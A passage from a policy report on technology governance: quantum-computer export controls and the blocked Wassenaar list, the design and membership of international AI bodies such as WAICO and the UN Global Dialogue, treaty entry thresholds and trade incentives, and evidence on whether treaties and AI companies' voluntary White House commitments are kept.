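4. The ministry grants the licence, refuses it or adds conditions. A company that ships without one faces a penalty, which each EU country sets for itself. In the United States, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

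A general licence called EU001 lets European companies export most listed goods to a few close partners, including the United States, Britain and Japan, without applying separately for each sale.

Export controls can also cover knowledge. The European Union controls transfers by email, so sending a design file abroad may need a licence. American law goes further and can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here* (2026) explains that the US government did not require licences for quantum companies' existing staff from countries such as China and Russia. It instead requires the companies to report each year on what they share with these employees, and to report again within 30 days of one leaving.

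### How one member can block a common list

An export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same product from another country. So in 1996 supplier states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on which conventional weapons and dual-use goods to control. It is an informal group of 42 states, not a treaty. Members negotiate a list, then write it into their own laws and decide on licences themselves. Every addition needs consensus, so any member can block it.

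Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has vetoed new entries to its control list since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. This also held up the EU, which could add an item to its own list only after member states had accepted an international commitment to control it.

Governments responded by separately adopting controls with almost the same text. Spain introduced a national list in 2023, and France, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States were among those that followed in 2024. A June 2026 SIPRI backgrounder attributes the similar wording to earlier discussions at Wassenaar, where states failed to adopt the controls. They then used the blocked proposal as a shared draft for national law. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* instead treated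 the matching wording as evidence of a secret deal.

The EU bypassed the veto by adopting its own controls. In May 2025 its member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments outside the consensus decisions, and in November the Commission added a "500 series" of EU-only entries, including one for quantum computers. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a second group of such entries, which took effect on 20 November 2026 and mostly covers data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment.

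Wassenaar still works for less contentious goods. It published a revised list in December 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Most of the EU's changes in 2026 came from Wassenaar and the three similar groups for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. But Russia is no longer the only difficulty. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

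### Where the lists draw the line

The quantum entry combines the number of physical qubits that a machine can control and use together with the average error of its C-NOT operation. A C-NOT is a basic operation on two qubits that flips the second if the first is 1. A machine with more qubits can have a higher average error and still need a licence.

| Working physical qubits | Needs a licence if the average C-NOT error is at most |
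|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

Errors matter because they accumulate. If each operation fails 0.1 per cent of the time, a calculation with 1,000 operations has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finishing without an error. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance is about one in 23,000. A large machine with a high error rate may therefore be less useful than a small, accurate one.

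Quantinuum's Helios, launched in 2025, falls just outside the controls. It has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 per cent, and machines with fewer than 100 qubits need a licence only if their error rate is 0.01 per cent or lower. With two more qubits and the same error rate, Helios would need one. Its planned successor, Sol, would have 192 qubits and would need a licence if it were at least as accurate as Helios. Google's Willow has 105 qubits but is not controlled because its error rate, about 0.3 per cent, is too high. The lists also exempt quantum annealers, which can have thousands of qubits but are built for optimisation problems and cannot run Shor's algorithm.

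The controls also cover parts. An American or European company may need a licence to export a powerful dilution refrigerator, which cools some kinds of qubit to within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero. The parts may matter more than the finished computers, because a country that wants its own quantum industry will usually buy parts and build the computers itself.

### Limits for machines that hardly exist

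The lowest limit is hard to defend as protection against code-breaking. A single large conventional server can store the full state of 34 qubits in about 275 gigabytes of memory. Breaking widely used encryption would take a far larger quantum computer. PC Gamer concluded in 2024 that the quantum computers of the time were so far from being able to do this that there was no logical reason to restrict them.

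Nguyen (2025), writing in a law journal, argues that these controls depend less on the number of qubits than on the stories governments believe about what quantum computers will do. *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that other legal critics worry about the precedent. They say trade law's security exceptions are loose enough for states to restrict a technology before any threat exists, which leaves companies unsure what will be restricted next.

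Governments can fairly reply that they can't recall an exported machine once they discover that it is dangerous, and that the buyer's engineers will have learned from it. Estimates of the hardware needed to break encryption have also been falling quickly. Even the 34-qubit limit makes more sense when considered together with its error rate. A machine that accurate would be no threat by itself, but its qubits would be excellent building blocks for a larger one.

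This reasoning justifies an early limit but not a permanent one. If ordinary commercial machines soon have 200 accurate qubits, licensing officers will spend their time reviewing sales to hospitals and universities. States that agreed on their limits through a blocked negotiation will then need another way to raise those limits together.

### How Europe, South Korea and the United States coordinate

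In its webinar *Managing Quantum Computer Export Controls in an Era of Geopolitical Competition*, SIPRI describes EU states, South Korea and the United States as key partners in developing quantum computers. Their laws are separate, and they coordinate mainly by controlling the same items and then easing trade with one another.

The United States uses its licensing rules to give countries that adopt similar controls easier access to American quantum equipment, without needing a treaty. Its September 2024 rule requires a licence for quantum exports to almost every country, including Canada and Britain, but exempts exports to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The first to qualify were Australia, Japan and close allies in Western Europe, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*.

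South Korea has similar controls, but EU001 does not cover it, so a European company needs a different licence to sell a listed machine there. QuIC, which represents Europe's quantum industry, wants the EU to add South Korea to EU001 and to speed up licensing generally. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Quantum Export Controls* that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take. The case for adding South Korea is persuasive without such data, because treating a country with matching controls as less trustworthy weakens its reason to keep them.

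Differences like this help explain why observers disagree about how consistent national controls are. Nguyen calls the national entries "virtually identical", while Dekker, Lambert and Martin-Bariteau, in *Enabling quantum technology cooperation*, complain that controls in the G7 lack harmonisation. The definition of a controlled computer is nearly the same everywhere, but the paperwork, exempt destinations and treatment of foreign staff differ. Dekker and colleagues want the G7 to set up a contact group to align trade measures and secure supply chains.

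### The Quantum Development Group

The Quantum Development Group is an existing, wider forum with 13 members: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea is the only non-EU member that EU001 does not cover, so the group would be an obvious place to settle the matter.

The group held its fifth meeting in London from 30 March to 1 April 2026. The communiqué, published in the UK government's *Leading quantum nations to boost cooperation following UK summit*, sets three priorities:

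- security of research, investment and supply chains;
- more private capital for quantum companies that want to grow;
- shared priorities for international technical standards.

The text does not mention export controls and contains no deadlines or spending commitments. Governments could discuss controls under the first priority, but the second and third are about helping the industry sell more in open markets. Officials who attend for both purposes have to decide which sales to encourage and which to prevent.

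Companies take part as guests, with no seat or vote. The members promised "deeper engagement" with industry, investors and researchers on all three priorities, and the British technology secretary hosted a dinner where the delegations met British companies and investors. Excluding companies from decisions about who may buy a machine seems right, since a manufacturer has an interest in every sale. But governments need the companies' engineers to tell them which parts a rival could replace. They should ask buyers as well as makers, because the maker of a part has reason to exaggerate how easily customers could get it elsewhere.

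### What the controls have achieved

The case for export controls is strongest where there are few suppliers. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, identifies dilution refrigerators, specially purified silicon and control electronics as among the best targets, because a small number of companies in allied countries make them. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) summarises the institute's analysis. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy a Finnish refrigerator has to wait or find another supplier.

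*Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (2025), from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the controls pushed leading Chinese laboratories and start-ups to work with domestic manufacturers and improve their products quickly. Before the controls, Chinese scientists had little reason to risk an experiment on an untested local refrigerator when a proven foreign one was available. In ChinaTalk's *Quantum 201*, Constanza Vidal Bustamante of the Center for a New American Security, another research institute, says that in two years China went from having no suppliers of this cooling equipment to having more than the rest of the world combined.

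That is a count of companies, so it reveals little about the number or quality of the refrigerators they make. The controls also did not create the industry alone. RUSI traces it to years of state support and to signs as early as 2018 that American controls were coming. China would probably have built its own supply chain anyway, but more slowly. The controls may therefore have delayed some Chinese projects by a year or two while causing further controls to stop working sooner. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect, so it is impossible to say which is larger.

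The costs to Western companies are also easier to describe than to measure. *Quantum industry faces cross-border puzzle* (Goldstuck) reports on a survey of 160 quantum companies in 15 countries. Ninety per cent have foreign suppliers and 74 per cent sell abroad, and even firms with fewer than ten employees trade with several countries. Component makers generally serve more countries than companies that build whole computers, so they probably need more licences. However, respondents most often named the United States, Germany, Britain, Canada and Japan as the locations of both their suppliers and their customers. Much of the trade is thus between countries whose exemptions could remove most of the burden. The survey did not measure sales lost because of controls, and China's industry association did not help to run it.

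Western manufacturers may lose more to Chinese competition than to export-control paperwork. RUSI expects Chinese suppliers to begin exporting to Europe. European refrigerator makers would then face Chinese competition at home as well as the loss of customers in China. European laboratories that bought the Chinese equipment could come to depend on it.

The harm to research is the least documented. Critics quoted by The Regulatory Review warn that controls could fragment international research networks. A university might, for example, avoid hiring a Chinese physicist because of the reporting duties. But these warnings don't show how many projects have been cancelled. Governments could collect that evidence cheaply by asking universities each year which collaborations they dropped and why.

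### What like-minded states can do without a global agreement

While Wassenaar is blocked, a group of supplier states can still add items to their control lists within months, exempt one another from licences and warn each other about suspicious buyers. They can also stop competing for prohibited customers, provided every important supplier joins. If four of five refrigerator makers refuse an order and the fifth accepts it, the buyer still gets its refrigerator and the four lose a sale. MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, found that commercial interests and disagreement over technical details were undermining the controls of 2023 and 2024.

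Countries that jointly restrict exports of quantum hardware cannot stop another country from building its own. They also have little control over calculations that foreigners run remotely, since the machine never leaves the country. Companies that offer such access, as some do through the Open Quantum Institute, have to check their users themselves. Hardware controls also cannot stop better algorithms from making smaller machines more dangerous.

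Controls can also provoke retaliation. SIPRI reports that since 2023 China has answered American technology restrictions with its own controls on critical minerals, and that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks. If the largest member of a group of countries may trade away a restriction, the group cannot promise the other members that their lost sales will serve a common purpose. The group also has trouble persuading outsiders that its rules concern security, because many of the newer American controls target China, whereas Wassenaar's lists name goods.

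For these reasons SIPRI wants middle powers to keep the older groups working and to avoid using export controls for coercion. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, coordinated controls are likewise expected to lead to equivalent multilateral ones. That step would be fairly easy for quantum computers because the national lists are nearly identical. Most Wassenaar members already apply a text that the group could adopt as soon as Russia stopped objecting.

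## Deciding who belongs and winning over reluctant states

A single member can block a new entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. The members of an AI institution may likewise agree on very little if its founders admit every state, but admitting only allies may leave out the countries and companies whose conduct matters most.

### Three ways to choose members

An institution open to all states has the best claim to make rules for everyone. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 118 countries that belong to no existing international initiative on AI governance. An accident with a frontier model could harm people in those countries too. A government that helped write a rule also cannot easily dismiss it as foreign interference.

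Larger groups take longer to reach agreement. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, a group of seven would have a 93 per cent chance (0.99⁷) of unanimous agreement, while the UN's 193 members would have a 14 per cent chance. Real governments negotiate in blocs and trade concessions, so the true odds differ. But Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, also told a Geneva audience in July 2026 that agreement among all 193 was "almost impossible".

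A club of capable states can move faster and has more expertise. An agreement between the United States and China, which together have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, would cover most frontier development but give no say to about four-fifths of the world's people. Many existing clubs instead choose members by shared values. The G7 countries are all democracies, which helps them agree but keeps China out.

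Multistakeholder bodies bring in companies, which know the models best, and civil society groups. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI. But nobody elects these groups, and a large company can send far more staff to meetings than a charity can. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments still make the main decisions in such bodies, from setting the agenda to carrying out what is agreed. Membership may therefore give companies and civil society groups much less influence than it seems to.

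### The roles a company can have

A company can advise an institution, fund it, vote in it or obey its rules. Founders of institutions often promise "industry participation" without saying which of these they mean.

Advising governments is the easiest role for a company to justify, because governments need to know how models work. The risk is that nobody else involved can check what the company tells them. Publishing the advice and inviting competitors to respond would reduce that risk.

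Money from a company is riskier if the company can withhold it. A voluntary donor can gain leverage by threatening to stop paying, whereas brokers gain none from FINRA's fees because they have to pay them.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a long-standing precedent for giving businesses a vote. Since 1919, each member country has sent two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who vote separately. A new labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, so governments, with half, cannot pass one without support from employers or workers, and employers cannot block one with their quarter alone. This works because trade unions can speak for workers. People affected by AI have no comparable organisation, so giving AI companies a quarter of the votes would be much easier than finding a group to counterbalance them.

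A company that must obey the rules deserves a hearing and a right of appeal. It can also advise on the rules, provided the advice is public. Letting the company vote or make voluntary donations is harder to reconcile with regulating it, because it could then influence decisions about its own conduct.

### Four arrangements compared

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created along with the scientific panel, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can take part, and companies, researchers and civil society groups can join the discussion. The Dialogue meets for two days a year and does not negotiate texts. It gets no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and help from existing organisations.

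Camelli and de Mooij, whose paper Norway funded, want the Dialogue to produce a roadmap with annexes on testing frontier models, sharing compute and making national rules compatible. A concrete product would give governments a reason to keep sending senior officials. But the Dialogue's format excludes negotiation, and some of the annexes would need it, so governments would have to negotiate those elsewhere or change its mandate.

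The AI for Good Global Commission began work in Geneva the same week. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched it with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Critics wrote an open letter to Bogdan-Martin arguing that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone. The campaign group Access Now organised a rival "Not AI for Good" summit.

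The commission cannot make rules, which weakens the objection to having executives as members. But its task is to widen access to AI and build trust in it, so it would benefit from hearing from people who distrust the technology. It is modeled on a broadband commission from 2010, and a quarter of the world's people are still offline. This suggests that advocacy alone achieves little, although nobody knows how many people would be offline without the earlier commission.

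China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty organisation based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Thirty-eight states have now signed. China was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, as Beijing Daily reported, and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti.

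SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists three priorities for WAICO: building AI capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. It cites a Chinese estimate that 37 of the members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. But those 37 can have at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest known clusters, based on the UN panel's figures.

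The Russian analyst Anna Sytnik describes WAICO's rules in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Each state has one vote, and the council decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 of them could outvote China. But votes count for less when China hosts the staff and supplies much of the technology. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, has no permanent body of independent scientists and settles disputes by consultation. Its council may accept donations from companies and individuals, with no limit on one donor's share and no public register of donors. A Chinese or American AI company could therefore become a major funder without outsiders knowing.

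Of the four arrangements, only the Council of Europe's AI convention places binding duties on how its members use and oversee AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports that the EU, Britain and the United States were among those that signed the convention in 2024. A state is bound only once it also ratifies. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU do so, according to the Council of the European Union's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025).

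The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" but declares whether it will apply the convention's principles directly or take other measures it considers suitable (Council of the European Union, 2024). The EU can use its AI Act to meet this requirement, while a government with no general AI law could rely on much looser measures. This flexibility made it easier for the United States to sign, but it also means that two states can both comply and still treat the same company very differently.

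| | Who belongs | What companies can do | What it can decide | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Join the discussion | Nothing binding | Both entitled to attend |
| AI for Good Global Commission | More than 40 leaders and executives | Sit as members | Nothing binding | Neither government is a member |
| WAICO | States; 38 have signed | Donate, with the council's approval | Its own programmes and budget | China leads; the US is outside |
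| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the EU if it does | Obey national laws | Duties that bind its members | The US has signed but not ratified; China has done neither |

### Overlapping forums and the pull of the weakest

These overlapping bodies form part of a regime complex. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare 15 institutions and texts by how strongly each emphasises certain principles, with up to one point for each. They calculate

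orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The EU AI Act scores −2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5, the UN's Dialogue and panel 0, and WAICO +2. The authors, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, conclude that only WAICO and an earlier Chinese declaration both focus on sovereignty and development and are open to every state. Their table weakens this claim slightly, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all and scores +1. The scale is also lopsided, since a text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1 instead of 0. The scores are based on what the founders wrote, which may differ from what their institutions do.

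Still, the comparison helps explain why China founded a new body. Guey and colleagues call this competitive regime creation, where states dissatisfied with existing institutions build rival ones.

Many governments see no need to join only one initiative. Kenya and South Africa signed both the Finland–Norway call and the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO a month after joining Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Sytnik reports that the US government has drafted a warning that Pax Silica members could lose their place if they join the Chinese system. Seven of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, signed the WAICO agreement, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not.

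Competition between forums can be healthy, because each can try a different approach. It becomes harmful when states and companies pick the forum that demands least. Imagine that one forum's strict safety tests cost a developer $10 million and another's looser tests cost $1 million. If buyers accept either certificate, the developer will choose the cheaper one. But if hospitals and banks accept only the stricter certificate, and their business is worth $15 million to the developer, it gains $5 million after paying for the stricter tests.

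Buyers and importing governments can therefore prevent much of the damage by insisting on particular tests, no matter which forum certifies them. Camelli and de Mooij suggest a common minimum for documentation and disclosure, and model agreements for recognising one another's rules. Governments would also have to attend the meetings where people write the tests. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, complains that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while Chinese executives arrive with a plan.

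### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States has consistently opposed international authority over AI, but it has been less consistent about AI's dangers. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, according to the Associated Press, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. In the same month, however, he agreed to an incident channel with China.

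His tone softened during the autumn. In October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. These statements are compatible with voluntary rules at home and narrow agreements with China, but hardly with an international regulator.

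There are serious reasons for this position. The United States has the most to lose from a limit on frontier AI because its companies lead. In a body with one vote per state, countries without a single frontier developer could outvote it. American officials also doubt that China would obey a rule that nobody can verify, and a rule that only one side obeyed would shift power to the other. But leading in AI does not protect Americans from an accident in an American laboratory.

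China wants almost the opposite kind of institution. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the aim is to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, according to Yicai. China has promised them 5,000 training places and has offered 30 countries a weather warning system. Xi has also warned against stretching national security too far in AI, which The Business Times' *Waico* interprets as a reply to American policy.

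China's reasons are also a mixture of principle and interest. Most countries lack compute and a say in the rules, and Guterres made the same point at the Shanghai conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Open membership also suits China because its companies want customers for their models and its laboratories cannot freely buy American chips. An emphasis on sovereignty protects small states from interference, but it also protects China's censorship from foreign criticism. None of WAICO's three priorities would require a Chinese developer to admit an inspector or delay a model.

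### Entry thresholds and trade limits

A treaty can specify how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, so that no state has to act alone. The 2023 agreement on protecting life in the high seas needed 60 ratifications and took effect in January 2026. It also rewards states that join early, because only members can vote at the first meeting in January 2027, which will set up the secretariat and decide how to activate the agreement's funds. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* warns that 32 African states will miss those votes unless they join by 12 December.

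Counting states would be of little use in deciding when an AI treaty takes effect, because 60 countries without a frontier developer could bring it into force and change nothing. Negotiators could instead require that members together hold a set share of the world's computing power. With 75 per cent in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere, any threshold above 25 per cent would require American membership, and one above 85 per cent would require both countries. But a threshold that requires American membership also lets the United States block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not taken effect, because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China.

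The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together used two-thirds of the chemicals. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later stop exporting the chemicals to them. Every UN member eventually joined.

An invented example shows why the two measures work well together. A country's trade in the affected goods is worth 30, and complying with the treaty costs 10. Members and non-members may not trade with each other. If a share *p* of the country's trade is with members, staying out costs 30*p*, while joining costs 10 + 30(1 − *p*). Joining is cheaper when

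30*p* > 10 + 30(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3.

When half of its trade is with members, the country loses 15 by staying out and 25 by joining, so it stays out. When 80 per cent of its trade is with members, it loses 24 by staying out and only 16 by joining. A threshold brings in enough members at once for the trade limits to give other countries a reason to join.

The Montreal Protocol is a weaker precedent if the leading country refuses to join. In 1987 the United States was the largest producer of the chemicals it restricted, and wanted the treaty. If the United States refused to join an AI treaty, members that stopped trading with it would lose access to the best chips and many of the best models, and would probably suffer more than the United States would. China would be more vulnerable to trade limits if the United States were a member, but American export controls already apply much of that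 pressure.

The protocol let members keep trading with a non-member if they found that it obeyed the rules, and this provision is worth copying. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, is not a UN member and cannot join most treaties. A similar clause would let it take part in practice, though China might still object.

### Chips, markets and money

Access to chips is a strong incentive for countries that cannot make them, and the United States already uses technology to hold a coalition together through Pax Silica. Other countries cannot use chips against the United States in the same way. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips, but all four depend on American military protection and are unlikely to threaten the US chip supply. China, however, wants chips that the United States withholds, so Washington could offer some in return for inspections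 of Chinese data centres. The risk is that China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed.

Governments can use market access to bypass a reluctant government. If the EU admitted only models that had passed an agreed test, American companies might take the test even if the United States never joined a treaty. This is the most useful measure against a leading country whose companies sell worldwide. But it does not cover military systems or models that a company uses only internally, and the United States could retaliate against European exports.

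Side payments helped bring poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members set up a fund of $160 million, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity could similarly win over countries that want chips and training, if donors made the money conditional on joining.

Money is much less likely to persuade the leader. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to each of 20 countries and costs the leader 30. The 20 countries gain 80 in total, so they could each pay 1.5 to cover the leader's loss and still be better off. But if the leader would lose an advantage it values at 100, their combined gain is too small to compensate it. A concession in another field can sometimes persuade a state when money cannot. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the treaty could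 not take effect without Russia. In 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that year. The treaty took effect, but the United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out.

### Starting with the two leaders

When the reluctant state leads in the technology, a narrow agreement with its main rival has the best chance, because the leader gives up little and gets something only the rival can provide. Trump rejects an international regulator, but he has accepted an incident channel and, according to his Treasury secretary, the principle that people should take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither requires the United States to accept foreign inspectors or be bound by a majority vote.

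Early nuclear agreements may show how such steps can grow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The three governments wrote the text among themselves and then opened it to all states, and more than 100 had signed by October. The crisis probably did more than the hotline to make the treaty possible, but each agreement gave the United States and the Soviet Union practice in dealing with each other.

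France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. An American–Chinese agreement on AI would similarly not bind developers in other countries, and that gap could matter much sooner, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. The two governments would therefore need to open their agreement to other countries from the start and give them a reason to join.

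## Checking whether commitments are kept

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain largely kept the promise they made in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They moved their tests underground, and radioactive fallout decreased. But they went on to test hundreds more weapons, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Anyone judging a framework for AI or quantum computing should ask the same three questions about it:

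- Did the parties do what they promised?
- Did they change their behaviour because of the promise?
- Did the harm fall?

### Why full compliance can mean very little

A treaty can have perfect compliance and no effect, as Raustiala (2000) explains in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so countries seemed to comply almost perfectly, although the Soviet Union was probably falsifying its figures. In the 1990s, former Soviet states met the terms of many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed.

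Poor compliance can also hide real progress. If a treaty requires a 50 per cent cut in pollution and its members each cut 30 per cent, they have all broken it, but they have cut six times as much as countries that keep a promise to cut 5 per cent.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that governments keep most of their promises partly because they choose easy ones. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, but even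 the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Other scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, think governments mostly break rules because the wording is unclear, they lack staff or money, or circumstances have changed. These scholars prefer helping governments comply to punishing them. Help suits a regulator without trained staff, but not a developer that would lose its lead by obeying.

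### Finding out whether a promise changed anything

The cheapest method is to ask the people involved. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* does this for a voluntary World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Researchers questioned informants in four high-income countries 11 months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had not directly led to any significant change in policy or regulation.

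A stronger method is to compare how those who made a promise and those who didn't behaved before and after it was made. For example, a study could compare ten AI developers that pledged to test their models before release with ten that didn't.

| Developers that test before release | Signed the pledge | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| A year later | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
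| Increase | 3 | 2 |

Nine of the ten signers (90 per cent) comply, but six of them were already testing, so at most three changed because of the pledge. Two companies that never signed also began testing, perhaps because customers asked for it. If two of the signers would also have begun testing without the pledge, it changed the behaviour of only one company. That assumption may be wrong, because companies that sign a pledge often differ from those that refuse.

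### What the evidence on treaties shows

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed the effects of treaties using methods from medical research. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine their results. They covered 53 treaties, which Yun breaks down by field in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*.

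| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No significant effect |

Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, it was the only treaty design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, according to an interview with one of the researchers, Mathieu Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* One likely reason is that a country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, but gains nothing by torturing people because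 another country did.

Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort outside trade and finance. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. Yun's figures imply that the finding about enforcement rests on two environmental treaties, which may have succeeded for other reasons.

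The method has other weaknesses. Countries choose which treaties to join, and some join to deflect criticism of abuses they intend to continue. A treaty that attracts such governments can look harmful even if it does no harm. Hoffman and colleagues found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. But almost every country joined it within a few years, which left few non-members for comparison. Monitors have also become stricter over time, so a country's record can seem to get worse when its conduct has not.

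Whether a treaty appears to have worked can depend on which outcome researchers choose. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an earlier analysis by Beth Simmons, who found weak evidence that the convention raised measles vaccination and no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

Hoffman and colleagues combined such different outcomes by converting each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). An effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 has a Z-statistic of 4, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 10 has a Z-statistic of 1. The Z-statistic therefore shows how clearly researchers detected an effect, not how much good the treaty did. This is a particular problem for security treaties, because many aim to prevent disasters so rare that researchers have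 few cases to count.

The review is still a useful warning for AI because many current proposals rely on transparency and oversight without penalties. In the race game described earlier, monitoring without a penalty deters nobody, but it can reassure two sides that would both prefer to be careful.

Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects when small groups negotiated the treaty, and when researchers measured effects at signing instead of ratification. Poirier suggests that the attention and contact during negotiations may matter more than the law that follows. Small groups may also do better because their members already agree.

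### How companies scored on their White House promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies.

A research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreements partly reflect how unclear the commitments were.

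The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months earlier.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with governments and other companies | 53% |
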